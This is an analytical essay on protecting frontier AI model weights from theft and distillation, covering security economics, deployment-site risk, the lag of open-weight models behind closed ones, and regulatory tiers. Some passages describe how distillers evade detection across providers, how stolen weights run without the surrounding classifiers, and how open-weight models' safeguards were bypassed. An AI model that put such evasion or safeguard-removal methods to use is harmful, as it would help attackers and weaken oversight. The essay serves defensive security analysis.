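NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names the six firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these firms have taken billions of tokens from US models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also say that distillation is the core of how the firms develop AI, and that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

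Output limits would do little to prevent this. A token is about four bytes of text, so ten billion tokens are roughly 40 GB, or 4% of one day's traffic in the earlier example. A firm that collected them over a year would be hard to identify by volume alone.

The number of models matters more for distillation than for weight theft. A firm can combine answers from different models into one set of training data, but it can't combine pieces of their weights. The agencies list twelve US models that DeepSeek used and eighteen that Moonshot used, and say that the firms try to take the best abilities of each. A lab that offers one model for coding and another for images gives such a firm two sets of abilities to copy. Offering a slightly smaller version of an existing model probably adds much less.

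The number of deployments also matters because, according to the agencies, the firms spread their requests over the labs' own interfaces, cloud companies and resellers so that no single company sees the whole pattern. They also use intermediaries to get around the labs' regional restrictions. These tactics are harder to detect when a lab can't read the logs of the companies that host its models, as with Amazon's Bedrock. The agencies recommend that labs, cloud companies and resellers share what they find, and that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful.

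The warning dates DeepSeek's activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and links it to the R1 and V3 models, but the twelve models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two can't have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The lists may not be exact, but this doesn't undermine the broader claim. When the White House made similar accusations in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

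Distillation can replace weight theft for a firm that mainly wants a capable model. It needs no break-in, and the firm can repeat it whenever a better model appears. But Brown and colleagues write that distilled models typically perform significantly below the models they learned from. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that foreign firms should have little confidence in models built this way, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

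Serving a model publicly may make its weights less tempting to some thieves, who can distill the model instead by training another one on its outputs, but it also gives other thieves a way to reach the weights. Distillation isn't possible for a model that the lab keeps to itself, and it is a poor substitute for anyone who wants the exact model in order to remove its safeguards or study how it works. If labs get better at blocking distillation, some of the firms that rely on it may try to steal weights instead, much as British card fraud moved elsewhere once banks had closed the easiest route.

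## How security spending changes the result

The calculations so far used a fixed chance of theft at each site, but a lab can lower that chance by spending money on security. The argument rests partly on the claim that spending can't fully offset the extra ways in. That depends largely on what the money buys, because a lab can pay for some protections once and use them everywhere but has to pay for others at every site.

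### Costs paid once and costs paid at every site

A lab can write its model-serving software once and run it in every data centre. One key management system can hold the keys for every site, and one team can watch all the sites for signs of a break-in. Guards, audits, staff vetting and patching cost more with each site. Most protections involve both some fixed costs and some that grow with the number of sites.

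| Protection | Paid for once | Paid for at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Writing and reviewing it | Installing it and checking that nobody has changed it |
| Encryption keys | Building the key management system | Machines that can prove what software they run |
| Patching | Finding a flaw and writing the fix | Installing the fix, sometimes with a pause in service |
| Detection | A team of analysts and their alarms | Collecting logs from the local machines |
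| Staff | A programme for spotting insider threats | Vetting everyone who can reach the machines |
| Buildings | Rules on who may enter | Guards, locks and searches for hidden devices |
| Testing | Hired experts who attack the shared software | Attempts to break into the building |

Suppose the shared costs come to $60 million a year and each site costs another $4 million. A lab with one site pays $64 million to protect it. The invented lab with twenty data centres pays $140 million, or $7 million per data centre. Spreading the shared costs lets a lab with many deployments afford a detection team that would be too expensive for a lab with one or two, but per-site costs give it no such advantage. Adding a fourth cloud company with five data centres would cost another $20 million a year, plus the cost of adapting the shared systems to that company's machines. Adding a seventh model on the existing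 machines would cost very little.

A lab that rents its data centres doesn't pay for all of their security itself. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers. A large cloud company spreads the cost of guards and security engineers over many customers, so a rented data centre may be better protected than one the lab could build for the same money. The cloud company's protections don't extend to a customer's own server room.

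At RAND's higher security levels, a lab seems to incur more of the cost again at each site. Many of the measures at SL1 and SL2 are software or company-wide rules. At SL3, staff regularly sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices, and the lab secures its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4, the lab can't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it needs specialised hardware for every external connection to the weights, and may have to change how its data centres are set up. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a lab has to buy, install and guard hardware at each site. A lab defending against states therefore has a stronger financial reason to keep its weights in few places than one defending only against criminals.

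### How much security is worth buying

The standard economic model of this decision comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It describes a firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting a set of information. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the firm spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. The firm's expected gain from the spending is then:

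net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so the firm should stop well before its spending equals its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions that relate security spending to the chance of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of vL, the expected loss without extra security, and it is usually much lower. A firm with a 20% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should never spend more than about $740 million. In the example used below, the best amount for that firm would be only $44 million.

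The result depends on several assumptions:

- Everything happens in a single period, so attackers don't adapt to the firm's defences.
- There is one threat, and spending makes it less likely to succeed but no less likely to occur.
- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million.
- The firm already has basic security, so even a small extra sum does some good and there are no new fixed costs.
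- Enough spending can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes.
- No breach would be catastrophic.

Several of these assumptions fit model weights badly. A key management system has a large fixed cost and gives no protection if it is only half built. Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation, which contradicts the assumption that enough money can bring the risk close to zero. The 37% limit also doesn't hold for every plausible function relating spending to risk. If one of the model's mathematical conditions is relaxed, the best amount to spend can be as high as 100% of the expected loss.

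The assumption that a loss won't be catastrophic may matter most. Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic, and that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The warning covers much more than theft, but it puts at least some future AI models outside the range of Gordon and Loeb's model.

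The model also counts only the firm's own loss. If a thief used stolen weights to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the firm's security budget. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty allows it to spend more on security than its own losses would justify, but doesn't specify how much more.

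### The same budget with more sites

A simple case shows how spending and the number of sites interact. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft at one site is:

chance = 0.2 / (1 + z)

Here z is the lab's annual spending on that site, in millions of dollars. The function belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, but the figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how the risk of weight theft falls with spending. With no spending, the chance of theft is 20%. The first million dollars lowers it to 10%, while the hundredth million lowers it only from 0.200% to 0.198%.

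Every row of the table but the last combines the sites' risks using the formula for independent failures. In the last row, one control protects every site, and if it fails, it fails everywhere at once.

| What the lab buys | One site | Five sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million in total, split equally between sites | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| $100 million at every site | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
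| $100 million on one control that protects all sites | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the security budget is fixed, adding sites raises the risk of theft in two ways. Splitting $100 million across ten sites gives a thief ten chances instead of one, and each site is also about nine times as likely to fail because it gets only $10 million. The total risk therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of sites until it nears 100%.

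Spending $100 million at every site removes only one of those effects. Ten sites then cost $1 billion and are still ten times as risky as one. To bring the total risk back down to 0.2%, the lab would have to spend about $1 billion at each site, or $10.1 billion altogether, which is about 100 times the original budget.

This result depends heavily on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions, each additional sum cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Suppose every $50 million spent at a site cuts its risk to a tenth. Spending $100 million on one site still leaves a 0.2% risk of theft, but keeping the overall risk at 0.2% with ten sites now takes only $150 million each, or $1.5 billion in total. But splitting a fixed $100 million between ten sites is far worse than before, with a 74% chance of a theft. How quickly returns actually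 diminish is unknown, so it is unclear whether a lab could afford to offset the risk from extra sites.

A lab may also decide not to offset the risk from additional sites. Under the first function, a lab following Gordon and Loeb's rule would spend $100 million on security for a single site if a theft would cost it about $51 billion and someone were certain to attempt one. With ten such sites, it would spend almost $100 million on each, because the tenth site needs about as much protection as the first. It would spend about $1 billion in total and accept a 2.0% risk of theft. Each additional site would add about $100 million in security spending and another $100 million in expected losses, so it would be worth opening if it earned more than about $200 million a year. A profitable lab could therefore rationally keep opening sites, and its risk of theft would rise each year even as it spent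 more on security.

The shared control in the last row would avoid this and be very good value for money, but it is hypothetical. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out cases where a single investment protects several sets of information with correlated risks.

### Gaps that other spending doesn't close

No single control stops every kind of attack. RAND says that spending more to prevent one kind, such as running unauthorised code, doesn't make up for gaps in defences against another, such as physical access or human intelligence (bribery, for example).

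The risks from different kinds of attack combine in much the same way as the risks from different sites. Suppose one site faces software attacks, bribery and physical intrusion. Each has a 10% chance of success without spending, and the chance falls to 0.1/(1 + z) when the lab spends z million dollars defending against it. If the lab spends all of its $100 million on software defenses, the total risk is 19.1%, almost entirely from the other two kinds of attack. If it splits the money equally among the three, the total risk is 0.9%.

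More realistically, suppose the shared control stops only software attacks, and the lab has to deal with bribery and intrusion site by site. Software attacks account for half of each site's initial 20% risk, and bribery and intrusion account for the other half. If the lab splits $100 million between the shared control and site-by-site security as well as it can, the total risk is 0.4% with one site, 3.3% with five and 10.4% with ten. The 10.4% is lower than the 16.8% for ten sites without a shared control, but closer to that than to 0.2%, because the risk from bribery and intrusion still grows with the number of sites.

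RAND's experts had different views on which security measures matter most, but they agreed overwhelmingly on two: modern, well-built infrastructure that lets the security team see and control the lab's systems, and confidential computing. Deployments largely share the costs of both, although confidential computing also needs suitable chips at every site. A growing lab therefore doesn't have to pay the full price of these protections again for each deployment.

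At the higher security levels, though, a lab has to shrink its attack surface as well as spend more on protecting it. SL4 requires a smaller attack surface than SL3 does, small enough for experts to harden, review, monitor and test all of it, often by hand. RAND says this demands significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. The reviews also need people with rare skills, including experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, so a lab can't double the number of reviewers by doubling its budget. A lab may therefore reach SL4 more cheaply by closing a site than by protecting it.

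AI may make some of this review cheaper. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that buyers at big companies have significantly raised planned spending on AI models that detect software flaws. The finding is about companies in general, not AI labs, but the labs build such models and can presumably use them on their own code. A lab pays only once to find a flaw in software its sites share, so this should help with many sites as much as with few. It doesn't replace guards or prevent bribery, and attackers can use the same tools.

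### When several hosts share the work

When a lab uses several hosts, its security depends on money and effort that it doesn't fully control. The economist Hal Varian studied this kind of problem. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can combine:

- In the weakest-link case, security depends on whoever makes the least effort, like a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.
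- In the best-effort case, it depends on whoever makes the most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.
- In the total-effort case, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many builders strengthen one wall.

The weakest-link, best-effort and total-effort cases each describe part of a lab's situation. Guarding stored copies is a weakest-link problem if every host holds a full set of weights, because a thief who can choose will target the host with the worst protection. Finding a flaw in software that all the hosts run is closer to the best-effort case, because one good team can find it and warn the others. Spotting a distillation campaign spread over several companies is closer to total effort, because each company sees only part of the traffic.

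The table gives three hosts made-up effort scores of 8, 7 and 6, then adds a fourth.

| What security depends on | Three hosts | A careless fourth host (4) joins | A careful fourth host (9) joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Best effort | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Total effort | 21 | 25 | 30 |

If every host keeps up its effort, a new host can't improve weakest-link security and can't harm the other two kinds. Varian finds something similar when participants choose their own effort and their costs differ. As their number grows, total-effort systems become more reliable, while weakest-link systems become less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is unusually expensive. In the dispute over Claude, Habryka treated hosting as a weakest-link problem by claiming that a lab's weights are no more secure than its hosts.

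If the participants are identical, however, Varian finds that weakest-link reliability doesn't change with their number, whereas in the earlier formula ten identical sites are riskier than one. The results differ because Varian's weakest-link reliability depends only on the lowest level of effort, which fits an attacker who picks the weakest host and succeeds or fails there. The earlier formula fits an attacker who can keep trying one host after another, with a separate chance of success at each.

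Varian also shows why the benefits in the total-effort case may not appear. When participants act separately, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort, and the others rely on it. In protecting the weights, that participant is probably the lab. A fourth cloud company might contribute little to the search for flaws in shared software if it expects the lab or the other hosts to find them. Varian's model overstates this free riding, since a cloud company also has its own customers to protect.

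In the weakest-link case, the host with the highest security costs determines how secure all of them are. Everyone could gain if the others helped it pay, because their own extra effort achieves nothing while that host stays weak. A lab might therefore get more for its money by paying for better guards at its least secure host than by improving security at its own headquarters.

Contracts can also help, but Varian finds that making a host compensate the lab in full for any theft doesn't work well here. The lab would then have no financial reason to take care itself, and weakest-link security needs effort from both. A better rule sets a standard of care and makes a party pay only if it falls short. RAND's SL3 includes a standard of this kind, which is that security in the supply chain should match the lab's own. But a payment after a theft doesn't recover the weights, and the lab has to check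 every host against the standard, which is another cost that grows with the number of hosts.

### Whether growth pays for its own security

More deployments bring in more revenue, which a lab can spend on security. This is the best reason to think that a growing lab can stay as safe as a small one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October filing and other reports of its finances. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

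At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. Spending $1 billion on ten sites, as in the example, would use 1.5% of that. The $10.1 billion needed to make ten sites as safe as one would be less than 8% of the cash on hand, but more than a year's operating profit at the third quarter's adjusted margin of 11%. Anthropic also planned to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees by selling 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its November amendment.

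But revenue that grows in step with the number of sites may not be enough to keep the risk from rising. Suppose each site earns $10 billion a year and the lab spends 1% of its revenue on security. In the example's first function, the risk is 0.2% with one site and 2.0% with ten. To keep it at 0.2% with ten sites, the lab would have to spend about 10% of its revenue on security. If each $50 million spent on a site instead cuts that site's risk to a tenth, 1.5% of revenue would be enough. In both cases, the risk rises with the number of sites if the lab keeps security at a constant share of revenue.

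Growth also makes it harder to spend security money well. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown. RAND says that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place. A lab that doubles in size in six months can have the money for a secure data centre long before it has the building, the vetted staff or the specialised hardware. In the meantime, it may put its weights in whatever data centres are available to keep serving customers. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, which will presumably spread its models over many more machines.

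Speed is a problem for models as well as buildings. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures. The warning is about safety in general, and companies list many unlikely risks in investor filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, even a rich company could fall behind on security this way, because a model that needs SL4 might be ready while the lab is still building SL3.

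More deployments also bring more requests for exceptions. One customer's hardware doesn't support confidential computing, another can't install updates during business hours, and a third needs an engineer to connect a laptop to fix a fault. RAND's SL5 bars staff from connecting external devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical problem in a live service. A lab with one research site could follow that rule fairly easily, but a lab whose customers lose millions of dollars during an outage would be under much more pressure to make exceptions, each of which could leave a site neglected.

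How a lab raises money can also conflict with security. RAND's SL4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence, but a company can't vet everyone who buys its shares on a stock exchange. This is less of a problem at Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders have little influence because a single share held by its founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a trust chooses most of the directors.

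### The security that labs have so far

Labs don't usually publish their security budgets, and none of the figures for Anthropic's finances shows how much it spends on protecting weights. The best recent evidence is about how secure the labs are. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below SL3, which is enough to keep out criminals but not states.

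The sources are anonymous, and a single security level can't show that a lab is strong against software attacks but weak against bribery. If the report is right, a company with $131 billion on hand has not yet reached SL4, and lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason. Time, scarce expertise and reluctance to slow down research and sales are more plausible reasons. The report doesn't show that the number of deployments held either company back. Even a lab with one model and one data centre would need years to reach SL4 if it started from ordinary corporate security.

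RAND advises labs to have mature versions of one security level's measures in place before investing in the next. A lab that has to move up several levels within a few years should instead start early on the measures that take longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list physical infrastructure, personnel security programmes and supply chain verification as likely candidates. They were writing about research know-how, but most of the same items appear in RAND's plans for protecting weights. All three involve substantial costs at each site, so a lab planning thirty sites has far more to start on than one planning three.

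SL5 also needs technology that didn't exist in 2024, when RAND published its report. RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that use secret keys without releasing them. The new devices would hold the weights, run the model and release only its answers. The design cost would be shared, potentially across the whole industry, but every site that served a model would need enough devices to handle its traffic.

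States have an advantage because they spread their costs too. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure can carry out another attack for much less than the full cost of developing them. It cites an estimate that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

Varian's paper includes a short model of this kind of contest, in which the outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces attacks. A state that values a model for military reasons and already has the tools to steal it may well have the lower ratio if the lab counts only its own commercial losses.

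A government can change that by paying some of the lab's costs or by requiring the lab to count the public's losses. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. RAND expects that reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. Some of that help would be a shared cost, such as a warning that foreign spies have found a flaw in the serving software, which costs the government the same whether the lab has three sites or thirty. Vetting staff and guarding buildings to the standard of a top-secret facility would still cost about ten times as much for thirty sites as for three.

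## Which models are worth stealing

A lab that can't give every model top-level guards and vetted staff has to decide which weights to protect first. The chance of a theft is a poor guide, because it treats the loss of an outdated model and the loss of the lab's best model as the same event. Expected harm is more useful:

expected harm = chance of theft × harm if stolen, added up over all the lab's models

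Suppose a lab keeps ten old models on lightly guarded servers and one strong, unreleased model on well-guarded ones. The figures are invented, and dollars represent every kind of harm.

| | Ten old models | One unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft, each | 5% | 1% |
| Harm if stolen, each | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Chance of losing at least one | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $100 million |

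The old models account for nearly all of the chance of a theft, but they add only a tenth as much expected harm as the unreleased model. Deleting all ten would reduce expected harm by $10 million a year, while halving the risk to the unreleased model would reduce it by $50 million.

The sum stays correct even if one failure would expose several models, because the average loss is the same whether the models are stolen separately or together. The sum overstates the harm when models are close substitutes, since a thief who has one gains little from stealing another. Like Gordon and Loeb's model, it also assumes the lab is risk-neutral, so a lab that fears a catastrophe should spend more on protecting the unreleased model than these figures suggest.

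A model's value also affects how likely it is to be stolen. A state might work for years to get the strongest model in the world, but it wouldn't bother with one it could match for free. The 1% in the table is therefore much harder to achieve than the 5%.

### What a thief would gain

A thief gains most from a model that is much better than any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published for download. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the lab's model, the thief gains only a small improvement over what is already available. An old model may still be useful in other ways. For example, an attacker might study its weights to find ways around its successors' safeguards.

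Dangerous abilities make a model more valuable to a thief, especially when the lab restricts them. Anthropic writes that its "Mythos-class" models could give substantial help to people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological research, so it offers them to the general public only with filters. A thief who ran the weights privately would avoid those filters. But this advantage shrinks once an open-weight model has similar skills and weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system, and got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported something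 similar about another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

A commercial thief would care more about the model's commercial value. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens of output, so a company that uses a lot of it could save money by running a stolen copy. Selling access openly would invite lawsuits, so a rival might prefer to use the model in-house, or train its own models on the stolen model's answers without the lab's monitoring detecting it.

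The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At 4 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 1.4 TB, which would fill eighteen AI chips with 80 GB of memory each. A state or a large company has that many, but a small criminal group would have to rent them. Such a group might prefer a smaller model that it can run on its own machines, even if the lab considers that model less important. But it may not need to steal one. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier.

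### How quickly the lead disappears

Closed models, whose weights the lab keeps secret, currently lead open-weight models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index for the first part of 2026. The longest estimate is from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in April put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

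The gap in hacking skills seems somewhat longer. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, based its estimate on a different index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then compared the two models on three simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so that gap was about five months.

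These estimates imply a limit on how many of a lab's models have much value to a thief. The lab in an earlier example released five models a year for ten years and kept all fifty. If each was the lab's best at the time and the gap is six months, only the newest two or three are ahead of what anyone can download. That number doesn't grow with the archive unless the lab releases models faster or the gap widens.

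The gap also affects how much harm a theft does. If an open-weight model will have the same abilities in six months, the theft mainly gives attackers those abilities six months early. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, this head start let them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Stealing and posting the weights in April would have wiped out that head start. By October, after the release of GLM-5.3, the same leak would probably have done much less damage.

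Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap hides large differences between skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch on the index that Raschka used. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choice. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A thief who wanted exploits would therefore still have gained a lot by stealing a closed model that Kimi K3 had matched in general ability.

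Old closed models stay worth stealing for longer if other developers remove dangerous abilities from the models they publish. Maier describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. Closed models lose value because other companies publish the weights of their own models. If the leading Chinese companies stopped doing this, the closed models of 2026 might be worth stealing for years.

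### Variants of one model

The example with ten old models assumes that the less valuable models are different models from the valuable one. That assumption fails when products are variants of the same model, as with the two that Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale but limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

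Many of Fable 5's safeguards are separate from its weights. Anthropic runs other AI systems, called classifiers, that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without the classifiers and would have roughly what approved defenders have with Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos 5 to a few customers limits misuse through the interface but does little to prevent weight theft, because Fable 5 is available everywhere.

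Suppose a lab serves a filtered variant at twenty data centres, with the earlier 18.2% yearly chance of theft, and keeps an unfiltered variant at one site with a 0.1% chance. If a thief values both equally, the yearly chance that at least one is stolen is 18.3%. Making the unfiltered variant's site perfectly safe would lower this only to 18.2%, because almost all of the risk comes from the less protected variant.

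Safeguards trained into the weights do little to make a model less worth stealing. AISI notes that someone with the weights can often easily reverse training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A variant is worth less to a thief only if it lacks the harmful ability, rather than just refusing to use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a variant. If it is, Moonshot most needs to guard any version it saved before reducing the model's exploit skills.

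Variants also change how a lab should calculate expected harm. A lab with five variants of one model should count the harm once and multiply it by the chance of losing at least one of them, because a second theft gives the thief little new. Anthropic planned a further arrangement for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Although a product list would then show three items, they would all amount to the same model for a thief.

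### A cheap model as a way in

The expected harm from a minor model also depends on whether an attacker can use its server to reach a more valuable one. The ten old models each have a 5% chance of a break-in. If one break-in in ten leads to the unreleased model, perhaps through a password that works on both systems, the ten servers together create a 4.9% chance that it is stolen. Combined with the unreleased model's own 1% risk, this raises its chance of theft to 5.8% and the expected harm from losing it from $100 million to $584 million a year. Most of that expected harm comes through the old models, even though they seemed nearly harmless when the lab judged them by their own value.

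The lab could isolate the old models so that fewer break-ins lead to the unreleased model. If only one in a thousand did, the ten servers would add about $5 million a year to the expected loss. Deleting the old weights would help only if the lab also shut down the servers or cut their connections.

A lab sometimes has a good reason to connect models of different value. Fable 5's service depends on Opus 4.8 to answer the requests that the classifiers block. The two models can run on separate machines, and passing a request from one to the other needn't give an intruder access to either set of weights, but any software that handles requests for both is a shared point of compromise. The classifiers are much less capable than Fable 5, but they are also worth stealing because a thief could practise getting past them without Anthropic seeing the failed attempts.

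### How rules sort models

Most large AI companies say they protect models according to what the models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. All but Naver's include security for model weights, and nine define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires suitable security controls during development for models with "High" capability, so the protection has to be in place before the model has any customers.

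Anthropic also applies capability tiers to monitoring. With Fable 5, it began requiring that business customers' traffic on Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The rule is meant to help Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests, and it doesn't apply to less capable models.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which also calls for a register of weights, requires signatories to sort systemic risks into measurable tiers based on what models can do. Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which sets out the requirement beside five companies' own policies. The code's drafters expected the rules for systemic risk to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

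The Code of Practice exempts models less capable than a downloadable one, under Commitment 6 in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. With a gap of three to eight months between closed and downloadable models, this exemption probably covers most closed models more than about eight months old.

The code's exemption might already cover some newer models. On the index that Raschka used, Fable 5 scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about five months after Fable 5's launch. If a general index were enough to decide whether the exemption applies, a signatory could have stopped applying the code's security measures in November to Fable 5's weights, which Mythos 5 shares. But AISI found that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were comparable in its hacking tests, not that Mythos 5 was inferior, and Mythos 5 may be better at writing exploits, an ability that Moonshot reduced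 in Kimi. The sensible reading is that the security measures still apply to a model as long as it is ahead in any dangerous skill, though a lab that wanted to save money could argue for a looser reading.

The exemption also applies to individual models, but thieves attack systems, so a lab could correctly treat an old model as exempt and still leave a way in to a new one. The duty to protect the new model presumably requires the lab to close that route, though a team working from a list of covered models could easily miss it.

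California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and METR quotes the law as saying that the framework's risk thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The framework must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the company hasn't published the weights, so the requirement would cover both a model that millions of customers use over the internet and one that has only been used inside the company. The law doesn't set a level of security for either.

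### Separate tiers or one standard

The main reason to use tiers is cost. In the earlier spending function, one site's chance of theft is 0.2 / (1 + z), where z is yearly spending in millions of dollars. Suppose each of the eleven models has its own site and someone is certain to attack each one. If the lab followed Gordon and Loeb's rule of spending until another dollar saves only a dollar, it would spend about $44 million on the unreleased model and $1 million on each old one.

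| Per year | Security matched to each model | The top standard for all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $54 million | $484 million |
| Expected harm from the ten old models | $20 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected harm from the unreleased model | $44 million | $44 million |

The single standard costs another $430 million to prevent about $19 million of harm. It would also slow down everyone who works with the old models and take up the time of reviewers the lab needs for the new one.

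But the advantage of tiers depends on sorting the models correctly. Suppose the lab spends $1 million protecting a model whose theft would actually do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm from that model is then $1 billion a year. In this example, the single standard is better if the lab makes a mistake that large with more than about 4% of its lower-tier models.

An error rate of 4% seems high for models that are a year old and clearly weaker than several open-weight ones, but quite low for new models. A new model's weights exist before anyone has finished testing it, the tests may miss an ability that users discover later, and a lab that relied on a general score might overlook one exceptional skill. RAND expects that security measures may eventually depend on each model's assessed risk, and suggests applying them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Tiers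 in general should follow the same rule. A model should start in the top tier and move down only after the lab has shown that downloadable models match it in every skill that matters, because the lab can correct an overcautious decision but can't recover stolen weights.

The cost argument also fails when models share a system. If all eleven ran on the same well-protected machines, $44 million would cover them all, and a lower tier for the old ones would save nothing. It could even raise the risk by adding less secure machines that connect to the protected ones. Tiers therefore make the most sense when applied to whole systems. Everything that shares machines, keys or administrators with the most valuable model, including all its variants, should meet that model's standard. The lower tier is for models that the lab has completely separated from the rest.

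### Models that a lab keeps to itself

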